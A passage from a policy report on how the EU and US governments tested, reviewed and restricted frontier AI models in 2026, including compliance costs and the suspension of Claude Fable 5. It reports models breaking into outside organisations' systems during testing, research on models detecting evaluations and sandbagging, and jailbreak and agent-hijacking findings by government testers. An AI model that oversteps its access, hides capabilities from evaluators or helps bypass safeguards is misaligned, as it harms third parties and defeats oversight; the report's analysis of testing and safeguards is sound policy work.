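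The Commission does not appear to have used this power on any model. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" for enforcement.

Events that summer had already posed a hard case for it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model got into three companies' systems.

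The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report. In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and whether they affected the EU. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that by December 6 the office was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, but a spokesperson said it had only sent requests so far. OpenAI had released two new top models since disclosing the break-in.

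The Act may not cover these incidents, because they happened during internal testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission can make two arguments from the Act's text in reply. First, the duty to assess risks includes risks that stem from development. Second, the exception for some models used purely inside a company doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). These arguments look fairly strong for a model that later goes on sale, since its developer should have assessed the risks of developing it, but weaker for a model that never leaves the company.

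The Commission is also short of testers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. The FDA's drug review programme supports more than 5,000 staff. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but they are scarce. A team of 36 can probably examine a few worrying models a year, but it couldn't have approved every important release of autumn 2026 without creating a queue.

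The Commission's record on social media suggests that any penalty under the AI Act will come late. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest ones in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. Part of the delay comes from due process. In AI cases too, the developer can see the file and answer the preliminary findings in writing, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the rules, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These rights make a decision more likely to survive in court, but they take time, and a model could be obsolete before its developer pays a fine.

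### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates concern a different part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that for an average high-risk system costing €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5 to 9 percent of the system's price.

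Researchers led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, made the underlying estimates. They also calculated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to run it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of the law, used such figures to warn that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000, or 4 percent of turnover. That is roughly the highest set-up cost plus a year's running cost, so it applies only to a company that doesn't already have a quality management system.

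None of these figures applies directly to frontier models. The Commission made its assessment before legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models, and testing whether a model can break into a network has little in common with documenting a recruitment tool.

A rough calculation still shows the scale of the cost. If a frontier developer employed 40 people on compliance at $750,000 each and spent another $20 million on computing power and outside testers, the total would be $50 million a year, or about 0.07 percent of revenue for a company with $67 billion in revenue. These spending figures are invented and probably too high, because the large developers tested for severe risks before the Act required it, and only the extra work counts as a cost of the law.

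The cost of compliance can also be compared with the cost of training. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second when training runs at 40 percent of its peak speed. A model at the EU's threshold needs 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, which would take about 7 million hours on one chip. At $2 an hour, the computing for the final run costs about $14 million. If testing and documenting the model cost $2 million, that would add 14 percent. For a model trained with ten times the compute, the same $2 million would add 1.4 percent.

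For the leading developers, these costs are trivial compared with what waiting might cost. Even the hypothetical $50 million is about a fortieth of what Anthropic might lose in a quarter if it alone were delayed by a month. The EU's rule is affordable mainly because it imposes no wait, so its low cost is weak evidence that developers could afford an approval regime.

### Small developers

The same arithmetic supports the objection that regulation entrenches large firms. A $50 million programme that costs Anthropic 0.07 percent of its revenue would cost a developer with $200 million in revenue a quarter of it. A small developer could spend less on its programme, but it would still have to design the tests, secure the model and write the reports.

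The Act exempts most small companies from the expensive duties. A startup that trains a model below the threshold has to produce documents but doesn't have to test for systemic risk, unless the Commission designates its model as posing such a risk. Developers who publish their models under an open licence are also exempt from some of the documentation. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it makes a large change. The Commission's 2025 guidelines define a large change as one that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than ordinary customization needs.

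These exemptions work well for businesses that build on other people's models, but less well for a newcomer trying to reach the frontier, the rival that large developers have most reason to fear. The newcomer's duties increase sharply when it crosses the compute threshold, however little it earns, and it loses the open-licence exemption at the same point. California's SB 53 avoids this by basing duties on revenue as well as compute.

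The threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. About eighteen models had passed it by May 2026, according to public estimates. Many startups, not only the largest companies, can afford $14 million.

The maximum fine is also harsher on small developers. It is €15 million or 3 percent of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. A developer with turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30 percent of it, ten times the share that a large company risks. Such a penalty is unlikely because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, but potential investors may still worry about it.

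Still, the rules are probably a minor barrier compared with the cost of chips and researchers. A company that can't find $2 million for testing is unlikely to stay at the frontier for long. Limiting the heaviest paperwork to companies above a revenue threshold would remove much of the remaining burden. Smaller companies should still have to test for severe dangers, since they can release dangerous models too.

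### Late launches in Europe

Several well-known AI products reached Europeans late or disappeared for a time. Their developers usually blamed laws other than the AI Act.

| Product | What happened in Europe | Law behind the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy |
| Bard (Google) | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide release elsewhere | Privacy |
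| Claude's chatbot (Anthropic) | Reached the EU in May 2024, ten months after the US and Britain | None named |
| Meta AI | Paused in June 2024, launched in March 2025 | Privacy |
| Llama models that process images (Meta) | Licences from 2024 excluded companies based in the EU | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, five months after the US | Competition |
| Sora (OpenAI) | Arrived in February 2025, almost three months after the US | None named |

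Privacy law caused most of the delays whose cause is known. Italy's regulator objected to how OpenAI collected personal data, and Ireland's regulator asked Meta to stop training on Europeans' public posts. Apple blamed its five-month delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that can require large platforms to open their features to rivals. Apple also needed time to add European languages, so the law may not explain the whole delay. Apple waited four times as long for clearance in China.

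All these delays began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Some companies may have held back because they saw the Act coming, but no developer was waiting to satisfy those duties. The list therefore doesn't support the claim that the Act keeps models out of Europe, and it is too early to disprove the claim for the period since. The list shows that developers will release in Europe last when they are unsure what a regulator will accept. The AI Act could have the same effect if the Commission punished a developer under a disputed reading of it, such as the one about internal testing.

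A European business that waits for a better model loses just as much whichever law causes the delay. If the EU added an approval regime, it could add to the delays from privacy and competition reviews, unless all the reviews ran at the same time.

### What the legislators postponed

The rules for frontier models nearly failed to become law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the compromise kept them.

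Pressure returned in July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the general-purpose duties began on time that August.

In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, citing "implementation challenges" revealed by consultations. The technical standards that companies needed were late. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU published the law on July 24, nine days before the original deadline, so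 companies that had prepared on time gained nothing from the delay.

The amendments also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The enforcement powers over general-purpose models still started on schedule.

The frontier rules may have held up better than the high-risk rules because they apply to a handful of companies, mostly American, that already do much of what the law requires. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, which have more influence over their own governments. A strict approval rule would also apply to few developers, but its delays would affect all those European businesses as customers, so it might not get the support that the current frontier rules have.

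### When a large market can set the rules

The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out. Ritchie and colleagues credit the EU with a "market-shaping power" that Britain lacks. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described how this power works in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). A large market can set rules for foreign companies if it has capable regulators and strict standards, and if the companies can't easily move their customers elsewhere. The rules then spread worldwide when it is cheaper for companies to make one version of a product than two.

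Leaving Europe would make little sense for the leading AI developers. If a developer with $67 billion in revenue earned 15 percent of it in the EU (a hypothetical share), leaving would mean giving up $10 billion in annual sales to avoid $50 million in costs. OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check within a month to get ChatGPT back into Italy, a much smaller market than the EU as a whole. A small foreign developer with $3 million in European sales might well leave.

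Testing required in one place easily carries over to others because a developer does it once. If a developer tests a model for biological danger to comply with the EU's AI Act, Americans get the same tested model, usually with the same safeguards. California and New York also require safety plans, so a developer can use one set of documents for several governments.

A waiting period wouldn't spread in this way. If the EU required 30 days for approval, a developer could release its model in the United States on the first day and in Europe on the thirtieth. With only 15 percent of its revenue at stake, it would lose at most about $300 million, whereas a worldwide delay might cost it $2 billion. While Europeans waited, criminals elsewhere could use the model against them. To delay the release everywhere, the EU would have to bar the sale in Europe of any model already released elsewhere. That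 would be a far more aggressive use of its market, and Washington would surely resist it. In August 2025, President Trump was already threatening tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

The EU's leverage is weaker still against a developer that publishes its model's weights and sells little in Europe. The Commission can fine the developer but may have trouble collecting, and Europeans can download the model from a server abroad. The EU seems aware of these limits. After the American midterm elections in November 2026, it renewed its push for a global agreement, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said she was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to Uuk.

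## The White House's review of models before release

The US government tests leading American models before release, but developers can legally refuse. It cannot fine the developer of a frontier model, as the European Commission can, or keep a chatbot off the market by withholding a filing number, as China's regulator can. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts how President Trump's administration built this voluntary system after spending its first year dismantling the safety measures it inherited from Biden. The administration had renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute CAISI, and Axios expected the office to switch from making AI safer to speeding up its development, but CAISI continued to test models.

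### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

The administration changed its mind in April 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic warned that frontier models might now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government wanted to see such models early to protect its own networks. It also vetoed some of Anthropic's plans to widen access to Mythos beyond the first cybersecurity partners, months before it had a formal process for such decisions.

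By early May, White House officials were negotiating with the main developers. Sources at the companies told Axios that the developers were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". On May 5, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release.

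Some officials wanted to go much further. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order under which advanced models would have to be "proven safe" before release, like drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then stressed that the administration wanted to support innovation, not bureaucracy, according to Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*.

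The drafted order dropped the requirement for proof and asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 90 days. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump was due to sign it on May 21 and that the White House had invited leading AI executives to watch. Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI czar, had raised concerns. On June 2 he signed a nearly identical order in private.

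The main change shortened the wait from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had asked for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. For a developer that has to wait while its competitors do not, 30 days does far less damage than 90 and only a little more than 14. Sacks therefore got most of the possible benefit of a shorter delay, but little else. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because the government would still decide which models to examine and help choose who saw them first.

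### How the June order works

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the review. Under the order, a review has four steps.

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, using a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, decides whether the model is over the threshold, after consulting other officials.
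3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can fix weaknesses in important systems.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order also sets no deadline for the NSA's decision or for choosing the partners. If the decision takes two weeks, the government uses its full 30 days, and the partners then have the model for three weeks, the public would wait 65 days. At the rate of progress METR measured, rivals who skipped the process would by then have models that could complete tasks about 50% longer than at the start.

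Much of the review can overlap with work the developer is already doing. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it, so a 30-day review could have fitted within that period. Sacks defended the shorter window with the same argument, telling journalists that developers could now comply without delaying releases. He also said the order was meant for models with a real jump in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not for every new version. The text of the order has no such limit and leaves the threshold to the NSA.

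The threshold is a weak point because a developer may not know in advance whether its model exceeds it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that classified criteria also bypass the public comment that federal standards usually go through. Dean Ball objected that most employees at the labs have no security clearance, so researchers wouldn't know whether the rules covered the model they were training. Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to handle exactly those questions, but they could still publish the threshold.

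Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted CAISI to run the evaluations and worried that the benchmark would leave companies unsure how much scrutiny to expect from the NSA, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Using the NSA is also awkward for foreign developers because, as Ropes & Gray point out, handing a model to American intelligence could raise security concerns in their home countries.

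The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. The five developers' agreements with CAISI fill some of this gap, because CAISI's work includes biological risks.

### What "voluntary" means here

Under a clause that the order's supporters often cite, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises officials to create a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. The clause stops officials from treating this order as permission to create a licence but doesn't affect any powers they have under other laws, so it is narrower than the ban on licensing that Sacks described. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to suspend access to Claude Fable 5.

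Developers also have practical reasons to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a company that stays out may be less likely to win government contracts, get federal cybersecurity resources or be chosen as a trusted partner. In the two-developer game, any expected penalty above 2 made waiting the better choice, and this holds whether the penalty comes from a statute or from a displeased official.

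A fine set by law is the same for every developer that breaks the rule, but losing the government's goodwill costs a company with large federal contracts far more than one that sells mostly to consumers. An administration can also excuse companies it favors. The order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue on the basis of the order if officials kept its model for 60 days instead of 30. The arrangement also may not last, because the next president can revoke the order quickly, as Trump did with Biden's.

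### A framework kept private

The 60 days ran out on August 1. Two days later, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that White House cybersecurity officials had settled the outline of the framework. On August 4 they discussed it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. There was no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

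A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy, arguing that the government would want to keep what it learns about offensive and defensive cyber capabilities private anyway, because that knowledge is strategically valuable. This justifies hiding the results for a particular model, but it is a poor reason to hide how long a review may last or what happens to a developer that refuses, since neither fact would help an attacker.

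Semafor also cites a Politico report that officials would vet only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper ones. This would keep the number of reviews down but leave out Chinese models entirely. It could also miss dangerous models, because prices fall quickly and a low price is a poor guide to what a model can do. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, took first place in October at half price.

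### The accord and the SI Force

By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models breaking into other organisations' systems, and Meta had joined OpenAI in disclosing incidents during testing. Trump responded on September 29 with a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The six signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign it.

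*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. The four layers cover a company's internal use of a model, which the June order applies to only when a release is coming.

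The arrangement closely resembles the auditing of American public companies, except in enforcement. Auditors of public companies follow standards set by a public oversight board, which can punish careless work. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the problem as solved.

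Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

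Trump announced the SI Force in a social media post, and its members adopted a charter at their first official meeting on October 15. A president can create such a group without Congress, but he can't give it powers over private companies that no law has given him. Clayton's group can therefore ask a developer to delay a model or recommend that an agency use its existing powers, but it can't forbid a release on its own authority.

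Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the SI Force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. If the period began with that meeting, it ends on February 12, 2027. The group also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and who controls and is responsible for AI models. The last two topics go beyond the June order, so the review could grow.

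In December the SI Force got the six companies to agree on dates. By December 31, each will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no date for finishing an audit.

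Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have any minimum standards for the auditors to check. More importantly, no release depends on the audit's result. A developer could hire an auditor on December 31, release a model the next day and receive a damning report in the spring without missing a deadline.

### Reviews in the autumn of 2026

The June order does not require anyone to publish how long a review took or whether it changed a model. Release dates give some indication of how much time was available for review. The table shows when government access to each of the autumn's top models would have had to begin to allow a full 30 days before anyone else outside the developer received it.

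| Model | Release | Latest start for a 30-day review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Early August |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 | August 31 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | September 28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By November 17 | By October 18 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About November 17 | About October 18 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18 | October 19 |

The review of GPT-6 Astra would have had to start around when the White House was showing the framework to developers. That timing is tight but possible, since CAISI already had an agreement with OpenAI. In late October, officials would have had four models from three companies to review at once. They may have managed this by shortening reviews or skipping models they considered minor updates.

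Google's launches partly resemble the sequence in the order. Argon went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners, much as a covered model would go to trusted partners, and Carbon also started with selected users. Neon, however, was open to the public on its first day. The NSA may not have designated Neon, or a few partners may have had unannounced early access. Google might also have limited Argon and Carbon for its own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos before the order.

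The dates are better evidence about delay. Google released the three models in the table within seven weeks, and OpenAI released its two 75 days apart. If reviews delayed these companies, the delays were short. This supports Sacks's claim that a 30-day window needn't slow anyone down, but it fits equally well with a review so light that it had no effect. The suspension of Fable 5 and the delayed launch of GPT-5.6 at least show that the government's involvement can slow a developer down.

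### The testers

CAISI has changed leaders repeatedly. In the spring, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out as director after four days. Chris Fall replaced him. By November the office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that calls the division tiny. The office had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

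PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) recounts from the same story that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, and a tester that answers to the president's staff may find it hard to report results that conflict with the president's opinion of a company. Critics had already doubted CAISI's independence from the developers. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that CAISI depends on voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government.

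CAISI's $15 million budget would be small even for a well-run office. If all of it went to testing 20 models a year, each test would get $750,000, including salaries and computing power. If each of the four models of late October had needed ten specialists, the government would have needed 40 at once, more than the EU's entire evaluation unit. The NSA has far more money and people, but its experts have other work, and they are skilled in breaking into networks, not in biology.

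The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. In 2025 the institute put its budget at about £66 million a year, nearly six times CAISI's, and had more than 100 technical staff. As in America, developers give it access to their models voluntarily. Levi and colleagues consider its role in testing models more firmly established than the American framework's. Britain has a much smaller AI industry, so the difference in funding reflects political choice more than need.

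Making tests compulsory wouldn't solve the shortage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluation in which CAISI couldn't block a model, and developers could release it after a deadline even if testing wasn't finished. The paper concludes that such a rule would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test. If four models were waiting and CAISI had staff to test only two, developers could legally release the other two untested once the deadline passed.

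### What government tests find and miss

Government testers have found flaws that developers missed. In September 2025 OpenAI described two previously unknown flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. CAISI then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and its attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

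The case supports outside testing more strongly than it supports testing before release. CAISI had early access to the product, but it found the flaws while attacking the version already on sale. If OpenAI had treated approval at launch as final, the flaws might have remained.

Britain's institute has looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found one for every system the institute had tested. But the time the institute's experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. A law that barred any model with a known jailbreak would have barred every system tested. A regulator would instead have to decide how many hours of expert effort a model must withstand, and revise that number regularly.

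Some dangers are too rare for any test of reasonable size to detect. Suppose testers try 10,000 times to get a dangerous answer and never succeed. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If users then make a million similar attempts, up to about 300 could succeed without contradicting the test. To bring that number below one, the testers would need about three million attempts with no successes. Software can make many of these attempts, but somebody has to check the answers. The calculation also holds only if attackers try the same things as testers, and clever attackers will try other things.

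Models can also behave differently when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could exploit such a difference in behavior. A simple instruction made leading models do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on ordinary ones.

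Neither experiment proves that any model has passed a government test by cheating. But models have become much more capable since then, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often recognise tests. Testers can respond by disguising tests as real work and examining a model's internal calculations. Both methods need closer access than customers get, and a developer can refuse that access under a voluntary system.

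A test result is easier to interpret when a model shows a dangerous ability than when it doesn't. If a model breaks into a well-defended network in front of the testers, it has that ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. If it doesn't break in, it may be incapable, badly prompted or holding back. A regulator can therefore have good grounds for stopping a model, but rarely for calling one safe.

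### Whether testing should be compulsory

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation thinks the government should test models without having the power to approve them. In his view, AI models resemble software or speech more than drugs, and American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission beforehand. He also expects approval to be slow, citing safety reviews of five to nine years for new aircraft, and expects American companies to wait while foreign developers publish models that anyone can download. He would rather strengthen CAISI, keep its relations with developers friendly, and fix the insecure software that makes AI attacks possible.

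His point about speech could matter in court. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government couldn't require a licence to publish encryption source code. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but never ruled because the government relaxed its rules. A developer that publishes weights could make a similar argument. A company that sells access to a model is harder to see as a publisher, particularly when the model's output is an attack on a network.

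The comparison with aircraft is of little use in judging a 30-day test, and better software wouldn't help against a pathogen. Castro's argument about foreign models is stronger, since neither the June order nor a stricter American law could recall weights published abroad.

Castro also warns that once a company needs permission, technical decisions become political. This concern has some merit, but it applies to the voluntary system too. He suggests that officials might use government contracts to impose conditions without passing a rule. A company would then face the same political pressure as under a licensing law, but without published criteria or a right of appeal.

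Mike Sexton of Third Way argues that the White House already has the final say over releases, so Congress should replace its improvised decisions with a predictable process. Developers can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time, and Sexton doubts that the public would accept this for any other product that could cause a catastrophe. He wants a mandatory judgment on whether each frontier model is safe to release. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and any decision to block a model would be time-limited and reversible.

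Sexton's case is stronger on procedure than on testing. A statute can give a developer deadlines, reasons for a decision and an appeal, but it can't provide a way to prove that a model is safe. He concedes that a favourable decision would be only an assessment. A law that let the regulator block a model only for a few demonstrated dangers would avoid this problem.

Castro and Sexton agree that CAISI needs more money, but they disagree about what should happen when a developer refuses a test or its model fails one. The leading developers already submit to tests. At present, the developer decides whether to release a model that failed or wasn't tested, unless officials can find some other law to stop it.

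## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the delayed launch of GPT-5.6

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, three days earlier, after American and British government testers helped attack its safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Congress had not authorized anyone to approve AI models, so officials used export controls on Anthropic and persuasion on OpenAI.

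### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A user who completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have the hacking ability of Mythos 5.

Amazon researchers found a partial way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend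 access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone.

| Date (2026) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both | |
| June 12 | Commerce issues its order; Anthropic disables both | |
| June 24 | | Sam Altman tells staff the launch will be limited |
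| June 26 | Selected US organisations may use Mythos 5 again | Preview opens to about 20 approved companies |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
| July 7 | | The administration clears a broad launch |
| July 9 | | OpenAI releases the models to the public |

### Why Americans lost access too

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, which a billing address doesn't show. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because US export law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export").

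Business customers made the problem harder. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that many requests reach a model through a customer's own software. If a Canadian nurse at an American hospital used a records system that sent questions to Fable 5, the hospital might have broken the order even if nobody there logged in to Claude.

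Weiss Ratings' investment analysis *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* estimated that Anthropic would need several quarters, and help from every company that distributes Claude, to build a nationality check. It found no public sign that Anthropic had built one. Until Anthropic does, another order restricting foreigners' access with immediate effect would probably shut a model off for everybody again.

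### How dangerous was the bypass?

Officials never published a technical case, so the government's reasons are known mostly from remarks and anonymous sources. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the bypass and that the problem was "easily resolved", according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Semafor also reported that Anthropic had dismissed the White House's concerns. The government may also have feared that a group linked to China could access Mythos through the bypass, though The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats this motive as unconfirmed.

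Anthropic tested the same tasks on weaker models that were already public. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many of them found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic was judging its own product, but Amazon or the government could easily repeat the test. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the government's testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

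Both sides could be right about the facts, since the researchers did get past a safeguard, but what they obtained may have been no use to an attacker who already had Haiku. They disagree about whether any bypass is a reason to withdraw a model, or only one that makes extra harm possible. Anthropic warned that applying the first standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. That seems right, because Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had found a far broader bypass in every system it had tested. According to Anthropic, nobody had found one that broad in Fable 5 by the time the controls ended.

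Still, a minor bypass can be the first sign of a serious weakness, and on the evening of June 12 officials may not have known whether this one was. That uncertainty justifies a short suspension much better than a long one. Once the comparison with weaker models was available, somebody needed to show that the bypass exposed a more serious weakness, and nobody did so in public.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate each bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. The June bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are correct, and an agreed scale would at least have given the two sides a specific score to debate.

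### The terms of Fable's return

Anthropic fixed the bypass with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, blocking any that look harmful. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

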